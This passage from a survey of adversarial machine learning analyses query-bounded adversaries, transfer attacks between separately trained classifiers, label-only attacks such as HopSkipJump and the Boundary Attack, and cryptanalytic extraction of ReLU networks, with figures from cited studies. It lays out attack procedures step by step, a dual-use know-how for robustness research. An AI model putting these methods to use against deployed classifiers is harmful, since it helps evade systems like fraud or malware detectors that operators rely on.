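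The learner runs the adversary's procedure on its training examples and answers each query with the label of the example the queried point lies near, since the two must have the same label. It adds the queried points and their labels to its training sample, then chooses from the class a classifier that fits the whole sample. If the adversary attacked this classifier, she would receive the same replies as from a perfectly robust one, so she would report no adversarial points. Because a perfect adversary never misses any, there are none near the training examples.

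To show that the classifier is also robust on new inputs, the proof assumes that a small subset of the points is enough to reconstruct a suitable classifier. The learner can record each added point as an original example plus the added point's position in the adversary's list of queries. This short description limits how far the classifier can overfit. The number of examples required is of order t · log² t, where t is the VC dimension divided by the square of the permitted error.

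The result also implies that if robust learning requires far more examples than this, no efficient perfect adversary of this kind can exist. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner suggest that the difficulty of robust learning may therefore matter less when attackers have limited queries. This should reassure a defender only a little, because an attacker who misses a few adversarial points isn't perfect but could still do most of the possible damage. Easy robust learning also doesn't imply that a perfect adversary exists. Straight-line boundaries under ordinary distance are robustly learnable from a moderate number of examples, yet the slivers rule out a perfect adversary.

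### Classifiers that abstain near their boundary

Some classifiers can also decline to answer, for example by sending a suspicious payment to a human reviewer. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares abstaining at random with abstaining on every input within a distance δ of the boundary, when both methods abstain on the same share of ordinary inputs, say 30%.

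Abstaining near the boundary hinders an attacker who already knows the classifier and wants it to accept an input just across the line. The classifier accepts nothing within δ of the boundary, so she has to change her input more. But Gaikwad argues that this defense works badly while the attacker is still learning the classifier. For approximate extraction with error ε, he gives worst-case rates of order d/ε queries under random abstention and d · log(1/ε) under abstention near the boundary, where d is the VC dimension, ignoring smaller factors. With d = 100 and ε = 0.001, these are roughly 100,000 and 1,000 queries.

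The proof of the d/ε rate doesn't support this comparison. It uses d special points that rarely occur in the data and assumes that each query has a small chance of hitting any one of them. This is true of queries drawn at random from the data distribution, but Gaikwad's model allows the attacker to query any point, so she can query the d points directly and repeat a query whenever the classifier abstains. At a 30% abstention rate, this takes about 143 queries on average for d = 100, however small ε is.

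The d · log(1/ε) rate hardly depends on abstention. The attack that achieves it runs d binary searches, and ordinary labels are enough to halve the interval at each step. An abstention only ends a search early. If abstention is random, the attacker can run the same searches by repeating unanswered queries, which multiplies the number of queries by 1/0.7. The gap of order 1/ε therefore disappears for the classifiers that this proof covers.

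Gaikwad acknowledges that labels are enough for a single threshold on a line, but claims that the gap persists for less favourable data distributions. Suppose the data are 1,000 points evenly spaced around a circle, and a straight boundary cuts off one of them. An attacker limited to querying the data points could need 999 queries to find it. If she can query anywhere, she can use a much larger circle with the same centre, so that nearly half of it lies beyond the boundary. Four queries find points on both sides, and two binary searches along the larger circle show which way the boundary faces. She can identify the point with about 25 queries, or 36 under random abstention. The difference between d/ε and d · log(1/ε) thus depends more on whether the attacker can choose her queries than on how the classifier abstains.

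Abstaining near the boundary can still help a learning attacker. When the classifier abstains, she learns that the boundary is within δ of her input, even if she chose the input at random, whereas from a label she learns only which side the input is on. Abstention also makes small errors easier to find. Suppose the classifier mislabels a ball of radius 0.01 and is right everywhere around it. With labels alone, she can't detect the ball until a query lands inside it. If the classifier also abstains within 0.01 of the boundary, the region that reveals the error has twice the radius, so a random query is four times as likely to hit it in two dimensions and about 1,000 times as likely in ten.

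A wide band of abstentions doesn't hide the boundary's exact position if it extends equally far on both sides, because the attacker can find the band's two edges by binary search and take the midpoint. Gaikwad notes that an attacker could exploit a sharp edge in this way, but doesn't rely on it because the method fails when the band is only approximate. A defender could therefore blur the edges.

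Combining the two rules quickly weakens the protection against an attacker who knows the classifier. If the classifier applies random abstention to one query in ten and abstains near the boundary on the rest, the attacker needs about 14 attempts on average to get an input near the boundary accepted.

Gaikwad's extraction experiments used a classifier that returned counterfactuals instead of abstaining, so they don't measure how much abstention reveals. A counterfactual is the nearest point with the opposite label. On seven tasks, an attacker who received a counterfactual with each label needed 5 to 200 times fewer queries to reach 98% agreement than one who received only labels. But all the targets were linear classifiers, and a single counterfactual is enough to extract a linear classifier exactly, because it lies on the boundary and the line to it from the query is perpendicular to the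 boundary. The attacker in the experiments needed more queries because she trained a new classifier on the replies instead of using this geometry.

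## Experiments without queries: attacks carried over between separately trained classifiers

An attacker can mount a transfer attack without making any queries. She trains a surrogate by running the target's learning algorithm on her own sample from D with her own random bits, finds perturbations that fool the surrogate, and applies them to the target.

The surrogate and the target differ only in S and B, the two things the threat model hides. The surrogate also gives the adversary a move for every possible input. Such a transfer experiment therefore tests a q-bounded adversary at q = 0.

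### From a transfer rate to an approximation constant

The transfer rate is the share of inputs that the target mislabels after the attacker has perturbed them to fool her surrogate. In the threat model, we judge an attack by the share of the white-box optimum it reaches, so we have to divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the target at the same ε.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a white-box attack at a given ε makes the target mislabel 95% of inputs. If perturbations built on the surrogate make it mislabel 60%, the ratio is 60/95, or 0.63, so the attack reaches half the optimum without queries. At 40%, the ratio would be 0.42, which is less than half.

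The true optimum may be higher than 95%, because known white-box attacks can miss some good perturbations. It can't exceed 100%, so the first ratio is between 0.60 and 0.63 and the second between 0.40 and 0.42. The uncertainty is much larger when the white-box attack is weak. With a transfer rate of 10% and a white-box rate of 15%, the attacker may have reached anything from 10% to 67% of the optimum. A transfer rate of 50% or more is at least half of any possible optimum, so no division is needed to show that.

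A high ratio can show that half the optimum is achievable without queries. Queries may still be unnecessary when the ratio is low, because another rule chosen without queries might do better. The averaged version of Theorem 4 doesn't help at a ratio of 0.42, because its guarantee disappears once the ratio reaches one third.

Averages can also mislead, because the attacker has to reach the required share of the optimum against 99% of training runs. With an average ratio of 0.63, she could still fall just short of half the optimum against 74% of targets, if she reached the full optimum against the other 26%. To show directly that she meets the 99% requirement, with 95% confidence, the attack would have to succeed against 299 freshly trained targets in a row.

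### Five separate samples of handwritten digits

An early experiment comes close to this design. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, split the 50,000 training images of MNIST into five non-overlapping subsets of 10,000. On each subset they trained a neural network, a logistic regression (a linear classifier), a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. For each of the 25 classifiers, they perturbed all 10,000 test images and adjusted the perturbation size until nearly all the perturbed images fooled that classifier. They then measured how many of these images also fooled the four classifiers of the same kind trained on the other subsets.

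The transfer rate was above 94% for every pair of logistic regressions and at least 49% for every pair of networks. The other three kinds of classifier were more resistant, with a clearer gap between an attack's success on its own surrogate and its success on other classifiers.

Since the white-box rates were close to 100%, each transfer rate is roughly the share of the optimum that the attacker reached. Against logistic regression, she reached more than 90% of it without any queries. Against networks, her share in the worst of the 20 pairings was within a percentage point of 50%. Five classifiers of each kind are too few to establish success against 99% of targets, but the results give little reason to expect that keeping the training sample secret would protect either kind at this ε.

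The ε was large, however. For the networks and logistic regressions, the attack moved each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Over 784 pixels, that is a straight-line distance of up to 8.4. Gilmer and colleagues found errors for an ordinary network at an average distance of only 1.3 from digits. A perturbation that goes far past the surrogate's boundary is more likely to cross the target's boundary too. With a smaller ε, the attack's success would depend more on the exact position of each boundary, and the ratio could be much lower.

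### How the ranking compares with the theory

On the digits, attacks transferred best between logistic regressions and less well between nearest-neighbour classifiers. The order was the same on the two-segment task, where nearest neighbour was harder to attack without queries than a linear separator. Głuch and Urbanke cite experiments of this kind to support their result.

The support is weak, because the nearest-neighbour classifiers may have resisted for a different reason. Their labels change in jumps, so an attack has no gradient to follow, and Papernot and colleagues suggest that this alone could explain why both they and the decision trees were robust. A poor attack on the surrogate produces poor perturbations for the target, whether or not the two training samples are similar.

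Support vector machines fit the theory less well. They are linear too, so we would expect attacks to transfer between them about as readily as between logistic regressions. Papernot and colleagues suggest that their wide margins may protect them, but the perturbations also differed in size. In a separate experiment, the researchers matched the average perturbation sizes of the two attacks by setting the strength to 5 for support vector machines and 0.25 for the gradient attack. In the experiment with five subsets, the settings were 1.5 and 0.3. If perturbation size is proportional to the setting, the perturbations were about a quarter as large for the support vector machines as for the logistic regressions. This difference may explain the support vector machines' place in the ranking better than their boundaries do.

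The networks were between logistic regression and the more resistant classifiers in resistance. The theory makes no firm prediction for them, because its lower bound for the spherical cap is too weak to give useful numbers.

The separate experiment also shows the value of knowing the learning algorithm. Papernot and colleagues trained one classifier of each kind on all 50,000 images, then attacked each with images perturbed using every kind as the surrogate. Depending on the surrogate, the decision tree mislabelled between 47.20% and 89.29% of the perturbed images, and the network between 0.82% and 38.27%. An attacker who picks the wrong kind of surrogate may thus fool a network on almost no images, even with its entire training sample.

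### Whether a network learns the same boundary twice

Transfer rates depend on both the classifiers' decision boundaries and the attack. Somepalli and colleagues compared the boundaries directly by measuring how often classifiers from two training runs agreed on planes drawn through three CIFAR-10 images. They did this for several architectures and training methods. The table gives results for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, with and without sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours weights that can change slightly without much effect on the training loss.

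| Network | Agreement, SGD | Agreement, SGD with SAM | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, SGD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.74% | 87.22% | 95.30% | 95.68% |
| VGG | 80.92% | 84.21% | 93.13% | 93.90% |
| Vision transformer | 75.13% | 75.19% | 75.49% | 74.72% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.51% | 68.06% | 82.04% | 82.18% |

MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the vision transformer but less consistent from run to run, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how predictable a boundary is. For ResNet-18, SAM reduced disagreement between runs by about a fifth while slightly raising accuracy. A defender who adopts SAM for its accuracy may therefore make her boundary easier to guess.

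Networks of intermediate width had the least predictable boundaries. Somepalli and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18 after deliberately mislabelling 20% of the training images. Very narrow and very wide networks divided the planes into a few smooth regions that were similar in every run. Near the minimum width needed to fit all the training examples, the regions broke into many small fragments, which differed between runs. Such a network would be preferable under Głuch and Urbanke's rule of thumb about boundary entropy, but test error also peaked near that width.

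These percentages measure how much two networks agree on a plane through three photographs, which isn't the same as a transfer rate. The plane consists mostly of blends of the photographs, whereas an adversarial perturbation is a much smaller change in a carefully chosen direction. Two networks could agree on almost all the blends and still be vulnerable to different perturbations, or disagree on many blends and be vulnerable to the same perturbation.

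Even an attacker who knew S and the recorded seed might not reproduce the target exactly. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) lists parallel execution on graphics processors among the main sources of randomness in training. B in the threat model has to include these hardware effects, which nobody normally records.

### Recent tests that change the seed or the surrogate

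Few recent studies isolate the effect of the seed or the sample on an attack. In 2026, Le and Cao changed only the seed, but they measured certified robustness, not attack success. Prastalo and Jablonka changed only the sample, and they measured disagreement on test examples. The share of digits that Le and Cao could certify varied so much between seeds that the white-box rate may vary too, so an experimenter calculating the ratio should measure that rate on the target, not on the surrogate.

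In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a Google network that identifies file types and whose weights are public. Using those weights, they fooled it in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file. They then developed a defence for a setting in which the defender keeps a small set of secrets. Against the defended classifier, an attacker with ample resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed in only 20% of cases. The comparison doesn't show how much protection a secret seed alone would give.

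An attacker can also choose a surrogate that differs from the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones, which are trained on perturbed images to resist attack. The adversarially trained surrogates produced perturbations that transferred better, both within and between architectures. Perturbations computed on one adversarially trained vision transformer lowered another's accuracy to 11.95%. That is an error rate of about 88%, and since no attack can exceed 100%, the attack reached at least 88% of the optimum at that ε. Experiments that train the surrogate the same way as the target can understate what an attacker could achieve without queries.

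The attacker's success also depends on the target. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies two main factors, the target's own vulnerability and the complexity of the surrogate. A high transfer rate may therefore mean only that the target is easy to fool, so the transfer rate should be divided by the white-box rate. Many papers use different attacks and perturbation sizes, and *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that researchers still lack a consistent and fair way to compare transferability.

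Transfer can also be hard to predict for a particular input. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites Katzir and Elovici (2021), who found it nearly impossible to tell reliably whether a given adversarial example would fool an unseen target. This matters to a criminal who has only one chance and would face serious consequences for failing. It doesn't affect the ratio, because the threat model counts successes over the whole distribution and doesn't require the attacker to know in advance which inputs will succeed.

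### When the attacker knows some of the training examples

A real attacker may have some of the target's training examples, for instance because the defender used public data. Suciu and colleagues tested several kinds of partial knowledge on a small MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.95%. They ran eleven experiments of 100 attacks each, restricting the attacker's view of the pixels, her knowledge of the architecture or her share of the training examples. In one, she knew only 70% of the examples.

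For each experiment they recorded the attacker's success rate on her own classifier and on the victim. With full knowledge of the victim, she succeeded 80% of the time. When they hid a frame of 3 or 6 pixels around each image, her attacks still worked well on her own classifier, but very few fooled the victim. A surrogate with one layer too few was similarly misleading. Nearly every attack worked on it, but attacks from a surrogate with the right number of layers and fewer neurons did better on the victim.

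The 80% is not a white-box optimum. The attack aimed for one particular wrong label, whereas any wrong label counts under the threat model, and another attack might have succeeded more often. Dividing a transfer rate by 80% could therefore overstate how close the attacker came to that optimum.

Suciu and colleagues explain that missing examples can also mislead the attacker, because her classifier may have gaps that the victim's other examples fill. In the two-segment task at z = 3, she can exploit gaps longer than 5.37. If she knows a random 70% of the sample and finds a gap of length 5.5 between neighbouring examples, the probability that the other 30% leave it empty is e^(−0.3 × 5.5), or about 19%. If she knows 95%, this rises to 76%. If she knew none of the examples and guessed that a given stretch of this length was empty, she would have a 0.4% chance of being right. Knowing 70% of the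 sample makes her guess almost fifty times as likely to be right, but about four out of five gaps of this length that she sees are still filled by examples she doesn't know.

### When one attack defeats every classifier

An experiment can show that an attack transfers between particular classifiers. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss ask when a single attack works against every classifier that a defender could produce with given resources. Gluch also co-wrote the query-complexity paper, but in the new model the attacker may submit any input, with no limit ε, and both sides have limited computing power.

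In this model, a learning task is a probability distribution over pairs, each made up of a data distribution and a true labelling. Both sides know the task and can draw labelled examples, but they don't know which pair applies. Gluch and colleagues measure each side's resources by circuit size, which is the number of logic gates in its program, including those that read the examples.

A transferable attack produces its inputs without seeing the defender's classifier. Every defender up to a set size must mislabel a substantial share of these inputs on average, and must flag them as suspicious about as often as it flags natural inputs. Without the flagging condition, the attacker could send inputs unlike any real data.

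An adversarial defence publishes a classifier with a low error rate and a rule for flagging inputs. The attacker sees both, but not the private string that the rule uses. Against every attacker up to a set size, the defence must either label most of the attacker's inputs correctly or flag them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

Lemma 18, the main result for classification, says that every task that is sufficiently easy to learn has at least one of the following, where S is any circuit size:

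- a transferable attack of size about S that works against every defender much smaller than √S
- an adversarial defence of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S

"Sufficiently easy" means that circuits of size √S/(4 log S) can learn the task and the resulting classifiers are no larger than S. An earlier paper by Gluch and others allowed a third possibility, a watermark that lets the owner prove a classifier is hers. The new result shows that this third possibility is unnecessary when one side has a quadratic advantage.

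The proof treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game. Each side's possible moves are circuits of size about √S, and the defender scores for correct labels and for distinguishing attacks from natural inputs. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that picks at random from about √S of its circuits. Combining those circuits produces a single circuit of size about S, which explains the quadratic gap.

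If the defender's best guaranteed score is low, the attacker's random mixture is a transferable attack. If the score is high, the defender trains an ordinary classifier and uses her own mixture to check it. She tosses a private coin to choose between relying on the mixture's own flags and flagging every input on which the mixture and the classifier disagree. The second check works because each input has only one correct label, so when the two disagree, at least one is wrong.

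The guarantees are modest. With one choice of constants, the attack makes small defenders mislabel at least 10% of its inputs while changing the rate at which they flag inputs by less than one percentage point. If no such attack exists, some defence either mislabels less than 25% of an attacker's inputs or flags them at a rate that differs by at least 0.005 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small could take on the order of 100 million inputs.

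### A blind spot that all classifiers share

Gluch and colleagues also use public-key encryption to construct a task with a transferable attack. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Each natural input contains the public key, a readable bit and an encrypted copy of that bit. The true label is the bit that the encrypted copy decrypts to. A classifier can learn the task perfectly by returning the readable bit, since the two bits always match in natural data.

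The attacker encrypts one random bit and puts an independent random bit in the readable position, so the two differ half the time. A defender who can't break the encryption can't tell when they differ, so she is wrong on about half the inputs, whatever her training sample, seed or algorithm.

A small change to the example fits it into the original threat model. If the attacker flips the readable bit of a natural input, the true label stays the same, but every classifier that returns the readable bit is wrong. She thus matches the best white-box attack by changing one bit, without any queries. Training runs that agree perfectly on the data can share a weakness, and hiding S and B does not protect them from it.

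### Attackers with limited computing power or few samples

The defender does not benefit from keeping her classifier secret in either case of Lemma 18. If the task has a transferable attack, small defenders lose to an attacker who has never seen their classifiers. If it has an adversarial defence, the defender can publish her classifier and still withstand small attackers, as long as she keeps the private string secret.

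But the lemma covers only very unequal opponents. Suppose S is 10^24 gates, so √S is 10^12. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a task has either an attack of size 10^24 that defeats defenders below 10^12, or a defence of size 10^24 that withstands attackers below 10^12. If both sides have about 10^24 gates, the lemma doesn't determine which side wins, and secrecy may still matter. Gluch and colleagues leave open whether some classification task has neither an attack nor a defence when the size advantage is less than quadratic.

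Circuit size also limits the number of examples a party can read, but Lemma 18 sets no separate limit on samples. Another theorem in the paper sets one for generative tasks, in which an input can have many valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, there is a task on which no fixed model trained with about K samples can withstand an attacker with only about √K samples, up to logarithmic factors. But a defender who draws about √K fresh samples after seeing the attacker's input can resist even attackers with about K samples.

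The attacker in that theorem sees the published model, so she is closer to the white-box end of the scale than to q = 0. She feeds the model's answers back in as new inputs, each harder than the last, until it fails. She then encrypts the input that caused the failure so the defender can't tell how hard it is.

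## Experiments that count queries: one input, then the whole classifier

In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot correct a perturbation that fails. If she can query the target, she can adjust the perturbation until it works. Experimenters have counted the queries needed for two tasks of very different size: finding a small change that makes the classifier mislabel one input, and copying the whole classifier. The formal model's task, finding a perturbation function for all inputs, is between these two in size.

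### How a label-only attack closes in on one input

The attacker has an image that the classifier labels correctly, and she wants the smallest change that alters the label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. Start from any input that the classifier labels wrongly, however different it is from the original. Mixing the original with more and more random noise will usually produce one.
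2. Run a binary search along the line from this input to the original, and stop just on the wrong side of the boundary.
3. Query a batch of points a tiny distance away in random directions. Add up the directions that keep the wrong label and subtract those that restore the right one. The total points roughly away from the boundary, deeper into the wrongly labelled region.
4. Take a step in that direction, then return to step 2 from the new point.

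Suppose the original is at the origin of a plane and the classifier gives the wrong label to everything above height 1. The first binary search ends at (3, 1), which is 3.16 from the original. The attacker steps straight up to (3, 2) and searches back towards the origin, reaching the boundary at (1.5, 1), which is 1.80 from the original. Another cycle takes her to (0.75, 1), at a distance of 1.25, and further cycles approach the nearest boundary point, (0, 1).

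In two dimensions, a handful of labels shows which way is up, but an image has thousands of dimensions. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for the quality of the estimate. If the attacker tests q random directions at right angles to one another in d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between her estimate and the true direction averages

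(1 + 2(q − 1)/π) / d.

For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, an estimate from a hundred labels is off by about 82 degrees, and an estimate off by 90 would be useless. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 150,528 colour values per image at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. For an image of that size, an estimate from a hundred labels is off by 88.8 degrees. Getting within 45 degrees would take about 2,400 labels for CIFAR-10 and 118,000 for ImageNet.

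The attacker can make progress with poor estimates as long as she keeps correcting them. HopSkipJump uses 100 queries to estimate the direction in the first cycle and 100√t in cycle t. Each binary search adds only about 20 queries, so about five cycles fit into 1,000 queries and about fifty into 25,000.

### From a million queries to a thousand

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) presents the Boundary Attack as the first effective label-only attack on deep networks for natural photographs. The attack walks along the boundary at random, without estimating a direction. At each step, the attacker makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original, then a small move towards the original. She keeps the result if the label is still wrong and discards it otherwise. She adjusts the length of the sideways moves so that about half of them succeed.

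On ResNet-50, a 50-layer network for ImageNet, the Boundary Attack took 1.2 million queries per image to converge, averaged over 20 images. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed about 7 evaluations of the network and 37 of its gradient. The Boundary Attack's perturbations were nearly as small as DeepFool's, with a median squared change per colour value of 1.0 × 10^−7 compared with 0.75 × 10^−7. At 224 by 224 pixels, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, these correspond to straight-line distances of about 0.12 and 0.11.

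On a scale of 256 brightness levels, a distance of 0.12 spread over 150,528 values is less than a tenth of a level per value. Saving such an image as an ordinary picture file would round most of the perturbation away. Brendel and colleagues point out that anyone who only needs a change too small to see can stop much earlier.

HopSkipJump uses the failed moves that the Boundary Attack discards. Chen and colleagues ran both attacks with the same budgets on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images that the networks had labelled correctly. The table gives the median straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

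| Data and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, one chosen wrong label | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
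| ImageNet, one chosen wrong label | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

These results are for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. A median distance is hard to compare with the threat model, which fixes ε and measures how many inputs the attacker can move into the error set. Chen and colleagues also report success rates under a fixed limit on the largest change to any single value. With 1,000 queries per image, HopSkipJump succeeded on about 70% of CIFAR-10 images while keeping every change within 8 of 255 brightness levels. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach that rate. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump succeeded on half the images with 1,000 queries and a limit of 16 levels.

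On CIFAR-10, the attacker reaches at least 70% of the white-box optimum at the 8-level limit, but she uses 1,000 queries for each image.

Chen and colleagues compare their attack, HopSkipJump, with white-box attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump with the same aim reaches a similar distance after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, they say it matches the white-box distance of 0.96 after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but that comparison uses HopSkipJump with any wrong label allowed, which is an easier task. With a chosen label, its median distance after 20,000 queries was still more than ten times the white-box distance.

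Label-only attacks can also show whether a defence moves the boundary or only hides it. Defensive distillation, a training method, reduced the success of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5% by making the gradients vanish. Brendel and colleagues attacked distilled networks using only labels and still found errors close to the original inputs, with median perturbations about 8% longer on MNIST and 50% longer on CIFAR-10 than without distillation. The same test could show whether the nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees in the transfer experiments were robust or merely had no gradient to follow.

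### Cheaper comparisons and help from a surrogate

Another family of attacks searches for the direction from the original input in which the label first changes at the shortest distance. Measuring that distance for one direction takes a binary search, but comparing a new direction with the current one takes a single query. The attacker turns the current direction slightly and queries the point at the old distance. If the label there is wrong, the boundary is at least as close in the new direction.

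Xu and colleagues speed up this search with momentum. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps track of the general direction of earlier improvements and tests small turns around the point to which that momentum leads. They report that ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT, a variant that uses surrogate models, were more query-efficient than 13 earlier attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with the size of the image changes measured by straight-line distance.

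They also prove, under what they call standard assumptions, that the gap to the best possible distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T cycles. The method they build on, accelerated random search, has such guarantees when the function is smooth and convex, but the function given by a network's boundary may not be convex. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended in two different places at similar distances.

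PARS-OPT and the attack in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) both take some of their test directions from the attacker's own networks. The formula for random directions indicates how many labels this can save. Even if a surrogate suggests a direction 80 degrees away from the true one on ImageNet, the attacker would need about 7,100 labels from random directions to do as well.

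*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that surrogates help. It tested 29 query-based attacks under a single protocol. The label-only attacks were evaluated 630 times on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using two distance measures and aiming for either any wrong label or a chosen one. In the summarised results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, CISA, which combines a surrogate with the target's replies, had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries in all four settings. Attack success and efficiency both rose between 2017 and 2022.

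An average number of queries means little without the success rate. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the usual convention, under which an attack fails if it finds no valid example within the query budget. Raising the budget can therefore raise both the success rate and the average number of queries, because the attack then also succeeds on harder images. Zheng and colleagues found that some images were hard for every attack, largely because they were far from the decision boundary. An attacker who can choose which image to alter will need fewer queries than the average.

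The target's architecture also mattered. Networks with smoother boundaries, such as ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, resisted queries better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, whose boundaries were more fragmented. This seems to go against Głuch and Urbanke's rule of thumb that a boundary with more entropy is safer, but that rule concerns an attacker who has to cope with all the pieces of the boundary at once. An attacker who cares about one image needs only one nearby piece, and a fragmented boundary may have more pieces close to any given image.

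### Three goals for a copy

An attacker who copies the classifier can compute perturbations on the copy for any number of inputs. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals. A copy has high accuracy if it labels ordinary inputs correctly, and high fidelity if it gives the same labels as the target, including the wrong ones. It is functionally equivalent if it agrees with the target on every possible input.

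Suppose the target mislabels 50 of 1,000 test images. A copy that labels all 1,000 correctly has 100% accuracy and 95% fidelity, while a copy that repeats the 50 mistakes has 95% accuracy and 100% fidelity.

A thief who wants a classifier without paying to train one needs the stolen copy to be accurate, but accuracy doesn't help an attacker who already knows the true labelling. High fidelity corresponds to approximate extraction, and functional equivalence corresponds to exact extraction.

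### Recovering a network from its bends

Exact extraction is possible for ReLU networks because their scores are piecewise linear. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. As the input moves along a straight line, the network's scores change at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, which changes their slope.

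Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 3). An attacker who can see exact scores can move along x₁ with x₂ = 0 and find that the slope changes at x₁ = 1.5. At that point she measures the change in slope along x₁ and finds that it is twice the change along x₂. The weights are therefore in the ratio 2:1, and the position of the change gives the constant. She can't determine the overall scale, but she doesn't need it, since doubling the unit's weights and constant and halving its effect on the next layer leaves the scores unchanged.

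She still doesn't know which side of the line the unit is active on. The unit max(0, 3 − 2x₁ − x₂) is active on the opposite side but produces the same change of slope. With 256 units in a layer, there are 2^256 combinations of sides to try.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) developed this approach in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. Their attack recovered one network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and about 100,000 parameters, and a deeper one with two hidden layers of 20 units, as Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) report in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. The number of queries grew polynomially with network size, but finding the active sides took exponential time in general. The attack also required scores with 64-bit precision. Canales-Martínez and colleagues later found the active sides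 in polynomial time, again from exact scores.

### Extraction from labels alone

Labels don't show most changes of slope, because the classifier returns "dog" on both sides. But the decision boundary is flat where no unit switches and usually bends where one does. The attacker can find a point on the boundary by binary search, measure which way the boundary faces there, follow the flat piece until it bends, and measure again beyond the bend. Several bends caused by the same unit reveal its weights up to a scale factor and a choice of side. Once she has recovered a layer, she can work out what the next layer receives and repeat the process.

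In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) claim the first attack that in theory achieves functional equivalence from labels, and report that extracting a network with 100,000 parameters took several hours on one processor core. Carlini and colleagues object that the networks had at most four hidden units and that the attack takes exponential time. Both can be true, because a few units can have many thousands of weights if the input is large. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of extraction difficulty.

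Carlini and colleagues reduced the computing time to polynomial. To find a unit's active side, they start from one of its bends and move along the boundary in both directions. An active unit influences the later layers, so the next bend caused by a later layer tends to come sooner on the active side. For some units this test is only slightly better than chance. If it is right 55% of the time, the attacker needs a vote over about 1,000 bends to be 99% confident.

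The method was tested on a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers, 832 hidden units and 935,370 parameters. On a 256-core machine, it took about 16 hours to recover the weights up to the choice of side, and about 8.5 hours to find the active sides. It identified every side correctly.

However, the experiment was a proof of concept that used the network's own parameters, rather than queries, to calculate the boundary's orientation. It also attacked each layer as if the earlier ones had been recovered perfectly. The 16 hours exclude sorting about a million bends by the unit that caused them, which would have taken weeks with a simple method. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) replaces that sorting step and reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

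Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. They discuss an earlier complete demonstration, added to an updated version of Carlini and colleagues' paper, but it targeted an untrained network whose specially constructed weights made the active sides much easier to find.

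Their main improvement also concerns the active sides. At a bend, the unit's own weights contribute to the boundary's orientation only on the active side, so comparing both orientations with those weights identifies the active side without further queries. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 units, they used 50 bends per unit and identified 506 of 510 sides correctly, compared with 337 for the walking method on the same bends. This comparison used noise-free data, so the complete attack needed additional checks.

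The complete attack targeted four smaller networks, each with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 16 units. Two were trained on MNIST and two on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Time to recover weights, except sides | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 hidden layers | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 25 seconds | 98.48% |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers | 14,090 | 106 billion | 66 minutes | 99.95% |
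| Fashion-MNIST, 4 hidden layers | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 2.5 minutes | 100.00% |
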